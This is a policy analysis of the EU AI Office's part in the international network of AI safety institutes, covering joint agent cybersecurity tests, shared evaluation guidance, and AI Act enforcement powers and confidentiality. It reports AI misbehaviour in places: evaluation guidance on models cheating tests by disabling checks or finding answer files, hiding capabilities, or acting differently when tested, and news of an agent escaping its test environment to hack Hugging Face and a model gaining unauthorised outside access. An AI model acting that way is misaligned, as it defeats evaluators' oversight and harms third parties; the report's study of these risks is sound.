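The public record does not show which settings the AI Office tested or which findings are its own. Adan and colleagues could record only that it ran cybersecurity evaluations and analysed test records. They estimate from the order of the names that it supplied four of the 70 contributors, compared with 11 from the UK and 14 from Australia. These counts are a poor measure of who did the most work. Australia also drew on outside researchers from bodies such as the national science agency CSIRO and the Gradient Institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

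The evidence indicates that the AI Office had people who could set up and run a demanding agent test alongside two other teams. That was a clear advance on February, when the office had only commented on a test that others ran. The European Commission went further than this evidence supports when it wrote that the office contributed "deep technical expertise" on evaluating general-purpose models.

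#### Why two careful teams can get different scores

Model E's results on Intercode show that a score can depend on the instructions in the prompt. The agent succeeded in 67.5% of attempts with the standard prompt and 62.0% with an added instruction to set out its reasoning. It made 790 attempts with each prompt.

If one institute had used the first prompt and another the second, their scores for the same model on the same tasks would have differed by five and a half percentage points, even though neither had made an error. Both prompts are reasonable choices, and many evaluators would have expected the second to raise the score, since asking a model to reason often improves its answers.

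The difference also affects comparisons between models. Model F succeeded in 56.5% of its attempts with the standard prompt, 11 points behind Model E. If one institute had tested Model F with that prompt and another had tested Model E with the longer prompt, the gap would have been half as large.

Chance may explain part of the difference. Seah and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each setting across both agents and both sets of tasks, and found no significant effect from changing the prompt. The agents were also inconsistent. Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, as did Model F for 45. An institute that gave each agent a single attempt at each task could easily get a different score if it repeated the test. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but changed little between five and ten.

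Evaluators also have to decide how to score repeated attempts. They can report the share of attempts that succeed, or count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. The second method gives a higher score for the same runs. It may better reflect the risk from a real attacker, who can often keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

#### Temperature, token limits and tools

The choice of tasks affected the results more than any setting did. Model E solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks but only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks, so calling it "good at hacking" means little without naming the benchmark.

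When the teams raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried many more different actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F's score changed much less, probably because its other settings already excluded its least likely outputs, while Model E's did not.

Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which model was sensitive to temperature. Their detailed results show that it was Model E, but their list of key findings names Model F, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. Model E is the more credible answer, because the statistical model, the comparison of scores and the count of different actions all support it. The discrepancy doesn't affect the general advice to check how each model responds to temperature before a full test.

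Model E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it solved almost no additional tasks when the teams doubled the limit to 5 million tokens. The transcripts help to explain why. In more than half of its attempts, Model E at some point restated almost the same plan from one step to the next. Model F, by contrast, gave up early in about 40% of its failed attempts.

Two agents can fail the same task, one because it keeps repeating the same steps and the other because it stops trying. The scores alone would not have shown this difference, and an evaluator might be able to help each agent in a different way. In one transcript, an agent tried to give up but got caught in a loop, announcing at every step that it was giving up.

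The teams also removed tools without changing the instructions, so the agents still expected to have them. Performance fell only slightly. An agent without the tool for system commands could write a Python program that ran those commands, and one without the Python tool could start Python from the command line. These workarounds used far more tokens. Because of them, testing how an agent copes without a tool requires removing the underlying program as well.

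#### Faulty test machines

Some failures had little to do with the models. In one Intercode task, the agent had to break a code using two files, but the instructions called one of them "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". This mistake directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another task, both agents failed all ten times. The analysts found that an agent could not download a file it needed, although the file opened normally in a web browser.

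To see how common such problems were, the analysts searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found signs of a fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. This method is crude, and the errors did not necessarily cause the failures. Seah and colleagues point out that the agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, and that more capable models probably would have.

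Still, the faults were common enough to affect the comparison. If every Intercode attempt that showed signs of a fault with the standard prompt had succeeded instead, Model F's success rate would have been about 17 points higher and Model E's about four points higher, putting Model F slightly ahead. That assumption is far too generous, so the true effect must be smaller, but estimating it would require examining the failures one by one.

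#### What the teams recommended

The teams drew three practical lessons:

- **Settings:** try out different settings on a few typical tasks first, and choose the best ones for each model before the full test.
- **Token limit:** set it above the point where more tokens stop helping. A comparable model can show roughly where that is.
- **Working tasks:** make sure that the agent has everything it needs to succeed, read the transcripts, and consider leaving out results from tasks with repeated faults.

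The testers cautioned that these lessons might not apply widely. They had tested only two models, both open, and had time for just two changes each to the prompts and tools. Their margins of error remained wide, and they had used an AI model to scan some of the transcripts, which would have missed some problems and reported others that weren't there. They also warned that a low token limit could conceal what more capable models can do, since those models might make good use of a higher one.

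### Why the exercises suited a future regulator

Members designed all three exercises to improve testing methods, and none produced a judgment on any developer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said in February 2025 that the results did not show whether a system was unsafe or fit for release. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the main aim of the third exercise as "improving testing methods, not ranking models".

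The teams in the joint tests called the models E and F instead of naming them. This made it easier for the AI Office to take part, since companies already knew that it would later enforce the AI Act against them. If it had helped publish a ranking of named models, the developer at the bottom could have treated the result as an early accusation.

The second exercise took the same precaution with Mistral, a European company under the AI Office's supervision. It was publicly known that members had tested Mistral Large, but Vij and colleagues reported the multilingual results under the labels "Model A" and "Model B", without revealing which was Mistral's.

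Using open-source models also helped, because the AI Office could test them without asking developers to trust a regulator with special access or confidential documents. The other institutes did not have to worry about passing on information that a developer had given them in confidence.

The office also gained experience it would need later, since the AI Act lets it evaluate models itself. A company that disputes a test result can rerun the test with another prompt and get a different number, so investigators need to be able to explain why they chose their settings, how many attempts they made and whether the test machines worked. These questions all came up in the cybersecurity tests, when a mistake would not have led to a fine.

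Errors in tests can mislead a regulator in either direction. In the cybersecurity tests and the pilot's mathematics test, the faults mostly lowered scores, which could make a dangerous ability look weaker than it was. Similarly, in the Farsi test of safe behaviour, agents seemed safer because they were clumsy. An office that trusted such results might fail to act on a risky model. It could also treat a developer unfairly if it compared a well-prepared test of one company's model with a hurried test of another's.

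In the joint exercises, the AI Office practised with friendly teams on open models under anonymous labels. An enforcement case might involve a closed model and a developer that disputes every step. The office would then have to obtain suitable access and decide whether a score is evidence of a breach, and the exercises gave it no practice at either task.

### How much of the testing did the office design?

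Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test is different from controlling it. They separate the power to decide what to test, and how, from control over the computers and models a test needs. They class the AI Office's part as "execution without design", meaning it ran tests that others had designed. By their count, it was the only member that ran models in at least one exercise without contributing substantively to the design of any. Kenya, by contrast, wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them.

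The contrast is useful, though the label may be a little harsh. Under their coding rules, an institute gets credit for design if it contributes its own test variations, and South Korea got credit partly for changing the models' temperature and size. Seah and colleagues report that each of the three cybersecurity teams varied different settings, so the AI Office must have run variations too. If it chose them itself, rather than accepting a share that the UK assigned, it deserves some credit for the design.

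As far as the record shows, the AI Office did not lead an exercise, contribute a benchmark or write any tasks. Other members without a leading role did more. France, for example, supplied a cybersecurity benchmark for the second exercise, and for the third it added tasks and tried a different prompt for the grading models. The EU's part was like that of a capable laboratory that joined late and followed someone else's plan. The office had been operating for only about a year by then, so a larger role would have been surprising.

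### Since July 2025

As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise published by the network, but some members have continued to test together in smaller groups. In January 2026 the South Korean and Singaporean institutes published the results of a joint test of whether agents can do ordinary work, such as customer service, without leaking sensitive data. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes it as a bilateral exercise, so the EU had no part in it. The AI Office is not known to have run a similar bilateral test.

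## What did the EU contribute to the network's guidance?

The EU's clearest and oldest contribution came in November 2024, when the AI Office and the UK coordinated a short statement on risk assessment. Members agreed a list of testing principles in February 2026 and a longer guide to automated tests in July 2026, but the EU's part in both is much harder to identify. The guide refers once to the EU's Code of Practice, once to a paper by AI Office staff, and ten times to a single American document.

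### The joint statement on risk assessment

A test measures what a model does. A risk assessment goes further and estimates how likely the model is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be and whether the risk is acceptable. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), members set out six criteria for a good assessment:

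- **Actionable:** it should help someone choose safeguards. Assessors can decide in advance how much risk they would tolerate, compare their estimate with that limit, and use example scenarios to show when a model would reach it. They may concentrate on the harms that are most severe or likely, or that society is least able to withstand.
- **Transparent:** assessors should be as open as possible about methods and results, while taking account of safety, privacy and commercial interests.
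- **Comprehensive:** it should cover many kinds of harm, use several methods, and consider what happens once people use the model in a product. Estimates should be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong. Assessors should also consider the good that AI might do.
- **Multistakeholder:** companies, academics, civil society and people whom the system may affect should have a say, and computer scientists should work with specialists in the risk concerned.
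- **Iterative:** assessors should repeat the work at regular intervals, before and after release, and use what they learn from monitoring.
- **Reproducible:** they should document it well enough for an independent evaluator to repeat.

Members set no threshold for acceptable risk and required no particular test. Each also kept the "flexibility" to carry out and adapt assessments under its own rules. This let the AI Office agree to the criteria without giving other members a say in how it applies the AI Act. It also let other governments agree without endorsing the Act. The statement's list of earlier initiatives omits the Act but includes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024.

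The AI Office coordinated the text, which ten members had to accept, but nothing public shows which criteria came from the office. The text uses the AI Act's term "general-purpose AI models", but only alongside "frontier AI systems" and "dual-use foundation models", which were the usual British and American terms.

NIST said members planned to ask experts how to put the approach into practice and to draw up a roadmap. The statement also allows for joint risk assessments, but members are not known to have published any. Their joint testing exercises dealt with testing methods instead.

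### The same ideas in the Code of Practice

Eight months later, many of these ideas appeared in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Before a company that has signed the chapter puts one of the most advanced models on the EU market, it must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process.

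| Criterion in the joint statement | Closest duty in the Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Define measurable risk tiers, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable | The statement suggests thresholds but does not require them |
| Transparent | Send the AI Office all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation | The full detail goes to a regulator |
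| Comprehensive | Assess four specified risks, such as loss of control and cyberattacks, and look for others | The Code does not list AI's benefits as a factor in deciding whether a risk is acceptable |
| Multistakeholder | Have qualified outside evaluators test the model, with some exceptions | Consulting experts or the public is only one of several suggested methods |
| Iterative | Run light tests during development, a full assessment before release, and monitoring afterwards | The company must define in advance what triggers a light test |
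| Reproducible | Carry out reproducible evaluations | The Code adds two further standards of scientific rigour |

The Code is far more specific about the tests. Its Appendix 3 deals at length with elicitation, which the joint statement doesn't mention. Signatories must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant criminals or attackers could, and must reduce the risk that the model hides what it can do. Their testers need suitable experience, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work. They also need enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. Where appropriate, testers should get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

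#### Did one text influence the other?

The two texts overlap in content and were written at around the same time. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the chapter's drafting said the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier. They had therefore started work before members adopted the joint statement, and either text could have influenced the other. The AI Office was involved in both projects, and one of the chapter's drafters, Daniel Privitera, was due to speak alongside Lucilla Sioli in San Francisco during the network's launch.

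This shows that influence was possible, but the public record doesn't show that it happened. None of the matching measures in the Code cites the joint statement. The drafters took "international approaches" into account when they chose the four specified risks, but they didn't identify those approaches there. Most of the shared ideas were common before either text was written. Scientists expect results to be reproducible, risk managers routinely repeat their assessments, and AI companies had already promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. A rare phrase or an unusual rule in both texts would be better evidence, but there is no obvious example.

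The Code has one definite link to the network. When signatories list the risks that a model might pose, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, from its scientific panel, or from other initiatives "endorsed for this purpose by the AI Office". The Code gives the network as an example of such an initiative. If members warned that models were making a new kind of attack possible, companies could therefore have to consider the warning, but only once the AI Office had endorsed the network as a source. No such endorsement is publicly known. The provision also concerns which risks to consider, so it would not require companies to follow the network's advice on running tests.

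### The principles of February 2026

By the time members published their next guidance, they had renamed the network and were focusing on measurement. The UK AI Security Institute listed eight points of agreement, drawn from the San Diego meeting and members' other work.

Several of the recommendations concern reporting. Evaluators should decide why they are running a test before they start, and state the reason in their report. They should explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and present the main findings in terms a policymaker can follow.

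Other recommendations concern the quality of the test. Evaluators should decide whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and adjust their elicitation accordingly. They should check their results even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts, and report how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

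Signatories of the Code already have similar duties on validity, reproducibility and elicitation. Appendix 3 does not mention language, although the EU has 24 official languages, so the principle on language more likely came from the multilingual testing that Singapore led.

Members also listed five open questions, and the Code already contains at least partial answers to all of them:

| Open question in the network | Position under the Code |
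|---|---|
| Should evaluations use "risk models"? | Signatories must develop risk scenarios, model how harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity |
| What should evaluators prioritise? | Signatories may use light tests between full assessments, and do more if the results call for it |
| What information should they share? | Signatories must give the AI Office detailed results |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Certain contents are compulsory, but smaller companies may give less detail |
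| How should they test whole AI systems? | The duties concern models, but signatories should consider the systems that may use them |

The AI Office therefore brought more settled positions to these discussions than a member without such rules would have. Those positions don't necessarily suit everyone else, because the Code is for a handful of companies with very capable models, while the network aims to help a much wider range of evaluators. Someone testing whether a model can summarise insurance claims, for example, may not need to estimate the probability of a disaster.

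### How the July 2026 guide works

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote *Best Practice* for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations developed. *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which a program, often another language model, grades the answers. It assumes that evaluators will use existing tests, and most of its advice is about measuring what a model can do.

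#### Setting an objective

Evaluators first decide what the test is for. They might want to compare several models or judge whether one could help a criminal carry out a cyberattack. They then define the ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and state what the definition leaves out.

Evaluators also have to check that a test measures the intended ability and not something else. If a chemistry test uses long, confusing questions, a low score might reflect a model's weak chemistry or its difficulty with the wording. Members advise measuring each skill separately where possible.

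#### Choosing a test

The next step is to survey the available benchmarks, read some of their questions and find out how each one grades answers. A benchmark can't distinguish between the best models if they all score close to 100% or all fail. Evaluators should also consider whether a model's training data included the questions, since the model may then have learned the answers.

Members warn that evaluators may choose a question because a program can grade it easily, even if another question would reveal more about the ability they want to measure. Evaluators should therefore decide deliberately whether to automate the grading, and check a sample of the program's grades against human judgments.

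#### Elicitation on separate data

Evaluators then settle the details of the test. They should grade every model the same way, but they don't always have to use the same prompt. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a shared prompt that suits only one of them would make the comparison misleading.

Finding a good prompt takes experiments, and members advise running these on different questions from those used for the final score. They suggest dividing a benchmark into three parts:

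- **Exploratory set:** two to five questions for getting to know how the model behaves.
- **Tuning set:** typically 70–80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** typically 20–30% of the questions, which evaluators leave untouched until they have made all their choices.

For a benchmark of 200 questions, this could mean 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test.

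The separation matters because an evaluator who tries many prompts will probably find one that does well by luck. If twenty equally good prompts each gave the model a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, the best of them would typically score about 63% on a set of 50 questions, assuming their results varied independently. In practice, results on the same questions tend to rise and fall together, so the error would usually be smaller, but the reported score would still be too high. Testing the chosen prompt on new questions removes this error.

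The split also leaves only 46 questions in the final test, so a score of about 50% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. Members describe their percentages as a rule of thumb and note that a large benchmark doesn't need such a large share for tuning.

#### Logging and debugging

Before a full run, evaluators should try the test on a small amount of data. They should keep complete records, because an average score is hard for others to check without them. The records should include the model's inputs and outputs, the grader's decisions, the version of the model, the company hosting it, the settings and the exact version of the code. Labels should show which runs were trials and which produced the reported results.

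Debugging continues throughout the test. A model may cheat by searching for the answers online, disabling a check that it has failed, or finding a solution file left on the test machine. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Evaluators should report when a model mentions that it is being tested, but a model may notice without mentioning it.

Sometimes the company hosting the model is at fault, as it may be running a compressed or badly configured version. Comparing early results with the developer's published scores can reveal this. Members also recommend reading transcripts, especially of failures, and using software to search them when there are too many to read.

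Members largely left tests of AI agents to other publications, because agents raise additional problems. The AI Office ran models in only one joint testing exercise, which was on agents, so the guide covers little of the office's most relevant experience. Members plan further guidance on agents, which gives the office a better chance to contribute.

### The EU's marks on the guide

The guide mentions the Code of Practice in one footnote, which explains internal and external validity and adds that Appendix 3 of the Code requires both, along with reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects what the evaluators meant to measure and not a fault in the test, and externally valid if it also holds outside the test.

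The footnote's "requires" is a little strong, because Appendix 3 binds only companies that have chosen to follow the chapter. The appendix also doesn't apply to every automated test. Between full assessments, signatories can use "lighter-touch" evaluations that don't meet its standards, and the Code gives automated evaluations as an example. The same benchmark would have to meet those standards if it were part of the full assessment before release.

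The guidance draws much more on the American document, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which was still an initial public draft when members used it. The members' three principles for designing a test (comparability, external validity and cost control) follow NIST AI 800-2. They also refer readers to it for more detail on objectives, the choice of benchmarks, elicitation, scoring and code. In its summary of the guidance, the UK AI Security Institute names it as the main publication on which the guidance builds.

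The number of references is only a rough measure of influence. The NIST draft was an obvious source for the guide because it covers almost the same subject. The Code sets standards for evaluations but contains few instructions for running them. For example, Appendix 3 requires tests to be reproducible without specifying which records to keep, a detail the guide provides.

British and Singaporean material is also more prominent than the EU's. Members refer to several UK AISI articles, mainly on elicitation, and to a Singaporean starter kit for testing AI applications. They suggest two software packages, the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The EU contributed no comparable tool or manual. This absence is better evidence of its role than the single footnote is, because practical guidance naturally draws on members that have already published practical material.

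The AI Office may still have influenced the wording, since the guide has no list of authors and officials could have commented on drafts without any record of it. But the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had hoped for much more. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of their statement, they describe the chapter as a possible "starting point for global standards" and urge the AI Office to be much more active internationally.

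The AI Office has meanwhile been doing related work on its own. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), it asked experts how independent and well qualified outside evaluators should be when they test models under the Code. It planned a workshop on these questions for 15 July, within days of the network's meeting in Seoul. The network was advising third-party evaluators on how to test, while the AI Office was considering who should be allowed to test models.

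### How much testing can a regulator demand?

The guide's other visible link to the EU is that it cites *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026). Nine of the paper's 22 authors work at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The research grew out of a workshop that the AI Office held in April 2025, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper isn't official policy.

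The paper starts from proportionality, a principle of EU law. When the Commission imposes a burden on a company, the measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. The paper applies these three conditions to a demand that a company test its model.

A suitable evaluation provides enough information about the risk in question. It should be realistic, rigorous, sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences in performance, and specific, meaning it measures something relevant to how harm could occur.

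An evaluation is **necessary** if no other test provides at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model or an interruption to the company's service. On a graph of information against burden, the necessary tests form what economists call a Pareto frontier, along which more information always comes with more burden.

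Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier. An expensive test may be reasonable for a widely used model that shows signs of danger, but excessive for a less capable model from a small company.

#### An example from cybersecurity

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three ways of testing for this ability:

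- **HonestCyberEval** shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. It is cheap and simple, but much easier than a real attack. Failure is therefore informative, while success is only a weak sign of risk.
- **BountyBench** is closer to the work of a security professional and can show at which stage a model fails. It requires several connected computer systems and costs more to run.
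- **CyberGym** covers a larger and more varied set of flaws, so its results are statistically stronger. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

All three pass the necessity test, because each can provide a level of information that the other two can't provide with less burden. A regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if it saw signs of higher risk. The paper connects this approach to the Code, under which the results of light tests can lead to more extensive ones.

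Starting with tests that need few resources is sensible, but only if evaluators can trust a failure. The paper acknowledges this by referring to a model that fails "convincingly and unambiguously". In the network's joint tests, faulty test machines and poor settings sometimes lowered scores. A similar fault in a screening test could end an investigation too early. Evaluators may also learn very little from screening the most capable models, which may pass easily.

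A more basic problem is the lack of an agreed unit for measuring information or burden. One evaluation may reveal more about an attacker's early steps and another more about the later ones, so there may be no neutral way to rank them. Mougan and colleagues accept that the final choice involves a value judgment and call for research to limit its role. EU courts give regulators some discretion in complex technical matters, but a company could still argue that a less intrusive test would have been enough.

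#### What the network took from the paper

The members cite the paper in their advice on choosing tests, as further reading for evaluators with limited resources. This is fair, since those evaluators also want the most information for the least cost. But the paper is mainly about how much testing a public authority may lawfully require of someone else. The guide leaves out that question, which does not arise for most members, and presents the AI Office staff's idea as advice on budgeting.

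### Results without an interpretation

Members left the interpretation of results out of the guide, although it was one of their priorities in 2024 and the joint statement advised comparing risk estimates with thresholds.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, an article by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) on the Canadian government's website, gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. If evaluators repeated the test with similar questions, the result could reasonably fall between 74% and 89%. A second model that scored 87% might therefore be no better. The article also advises evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer and to explain how far people checked the automated grades.

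This helps readers decide whether a difference between two scores is real, but not whether 83% is dangerous. For that, they need to know what the questions represent, what a criminal could already do without the model, and how well the safeguards work, and they have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

When the AI Office supervises a company, it can't leave others to decide what the test results imply. Under the Code, the company must compare its results with risk tiers that it has defined, and leave a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model. The AI Office then has to judge whether the company's reasoning is good enough. The network's guide can help the office check whether the tests were run properly, but not decide what the results imply.

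The members gave no reason for the omission. They may have wanted to begin with the basics, since the guide is partly for organisations that are new to testing. Agreement on interpretation would also have been harder, because governments that accept the same score may still disagree about how much risk to tolerate. The topics they have announced for later guidance concern AI agents, and they have not publicly committed to returning to interpretation.

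### The AI Office's article on risks

The AI Office's safety unit also wrote an article for the members' series on the open questions. The UK AI Security Institute's summary lists only the articles from Singapore, Canada and France, possibly because of timing, but the Canadian article includes the unit's article in the series and links to it. The EU therefore contributed more in July 2026 than the British summary suggests.

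The articles from the other members offer practical answers to three of the February questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people mostly use AI through applications, so testing only the underlying model can miss the risks they face. It recommends testing in realistic environments and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. Canada favours openness by default, but would withhold details such as dangerous chemistry questions or working methods for defeating safeguards. France's INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They can then begin with light tests and test more thoroughly if they find something. This resembles the approach in the Code and the *Science* paper, though testers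 with small budgets could easily arrive at it independently.

That leaves report templates and risk models. ISED advises evaluators to specify "which opportunities or risks" they are testing for, and links to the AI Office's article there. The safety unit therefore probably addressed whether a test should start from a risk model (an account of how an ability could lead to harm), but the link doesn't show what the unit concluded.

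The Code and the *Science* paper suggest that its staff would favour risk models, at least for dangerous abilities. Signatories of the Code must develop scenarios for each systemic risk, and Mougan and colleagues argue that a useful evaluation has to consider how the model could lead to harm. In their cybersecurity example, an attacker must find an unknown flaw and then exploit it. If finding the flaw is the hardest part, a model that is good at finding flaws removes the attacker's main obstacle. A high score on a general programming test would be much harder to connect to an attack.

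But a risk model can be wrong, and evaluators who test only the scenarios they have imagined will miss others. The Code therefore also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour. Risk models also take time and specialist knowledge that a small testing company may lack, and they add little if a customer only wants to know which model translates best.

INESIA's advice to start from the decision that a test will inform could reconcile these positions. Evaluators would then need a risk model when the decision is about preventing harm, but could often do without one when it is about buying software. The AI Office's decisions under the systemic-risk rules are about preventing harm.

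## What does EU law let the AI Office share, and what can it do with what it learns?

The AI Office can share its testing methods, its tests of openly available models and anything already public. It can't give the other members most of what developers hand over under the AI Act. The Act's only express provision for exchanging confidential information with countries outside the EU covers "regulatory authorities", and most members are not regulators. Information can move more freely from the other members to the office. A warning from another member could lead the AI Office to question a developer or test its model, but the office would need its own evidence before it could make the developer reduce a risk.

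### Four powers over developers

Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, and Article 88 of the Act requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office (Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). Four other articles give the office the powers that set it apart from the network's other members.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess the provider's compliance. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The purpose limits these requests, so the AI Office could not demand a document just because another institute wanted it for research.

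Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can do this either to check compliance when the provider's answers were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk.

The provider must then give access, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much the Commission can demand. The Commission can ask for access to source code, the computers that host the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can also ask for every level of access the provider's employees have, and make the provider turn off logs that would reveal what the testers did.

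Article 93 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024, copy in AGORA's online archive) lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and well-founded concerns. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

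artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* requires the Commission to find that a provider acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. The Commission can fine a provider for withholding information or access, or for breaching its main duties. Under the implementing regulation, it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

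#### When the powers began

All four powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The providers' duties and Article 78 on confidentiality took effect a year earlier. So did the Act's chapter on penalties, except for Article 101, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Articles 91 to 93 are in another chapter, which took effect on the Act's general starting date in 2026.

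These dates are easy to confuse. The online copy of Article 101 at artificialintelligenceact.eu wrongly gives August 2025 as the article's start date. The law firm Simmons & Simmons pointed out in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* that many reports had made a similar mistake about the investigatory powers.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act shortly before the powers began. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes some hiring software, but did not change when the powers began. The Commission's current texts of Articles 91 and 92 show no changes.

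By 6 December 2026, the AI Office had been in the network for 745 days. For the first 619 days, about five-sixths of that time, it had no enforcement powers over these models, and for the first 254, developers had no duties under the Act for it to enforce. Members published all three joint testing exercises during those 254 days, before Article 78 applied. Commission staff already had a general duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties, but nobody has yet seen how a network exercise would work under the full set of rules.

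Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to adapt, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. A warning about an older model might therefore concern a duty that does not yet apply to its provider.

### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission appears to have used only Article 91. Its first requests, in late August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers and had previously found the office very cooperative, said providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30, but this figure needs some caution because the article dates the requests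 to 1 September, a week later than Mätzler does.

In October the AI Office turned to specific incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office first reviewed documents that the companies had disclosed voluntarily, judged them insufficient, and then sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

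The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Other institutes in the network would probably want to see the answers.

The Commission was preparing investigations that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Its spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92, measure under Article 93 or fine. In September, however, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern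 mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The companies may have a legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers internal research.

The answer will also affect the network, because institutes often test models before release. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage. This is doubtful for a model that has never been on the EU market, at least until the Commission or a court decides how far the exemption extends.

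### What the AI Office can pass to other members

#### Methods, open models and published findings

The AI Office can give other members a method its own staff developed, such as a set of tasks or a grading program. A method contains no company secrets unless the staff built it around something confidential, such as the internal design of a developer's safeguards.

The AI Office can also test publicly downloadable models and share its findings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the Joint Research Centre is already studying Chinese, American and European models, and that it runs the Chinese ones on its own secure computers without having asked their developers for special access. The network's joint tests used open models for similar reasons.

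The office might sometimes have to delay publishing even its own findings. If a joint test revealed that a company had probably broken the law, publishing the result immediately could interfere with an investigation. Publishing it later would still not disclose a secret that someone had given the office.

Published material raises the fewest problems, because members can discuss a developer's released safety report or a published Commission decision like anyone else. The Commission can also describe its work in general terms. For example, Virkkunen said publicly that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not reveal any answers.

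#### What Article 78 protects

Under Article 78, the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act must keep the information they obtain in their work confidential. They must protect trade secrets, intellectual property and source code in particular, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's preamble, also calls for protecting the effective implementation of the Act, national security and the integrity of administrative proceedings. A test result can be confidential even if it isn't a trade secret, because releasing it might spoil an investigation.

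The duty covers information that the office obtains "in carrying out" its tasks, whether or not it used a formal power to get it. This includes the test results that companies send under the Code of Practice, even though signing the Code is voluntary.

Article 78 also restricts authorities to requesting only the data they strictly need, and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The AI Office therefore could not keep a permanent collection of companies' test records for the network's research, even if it never shared them.

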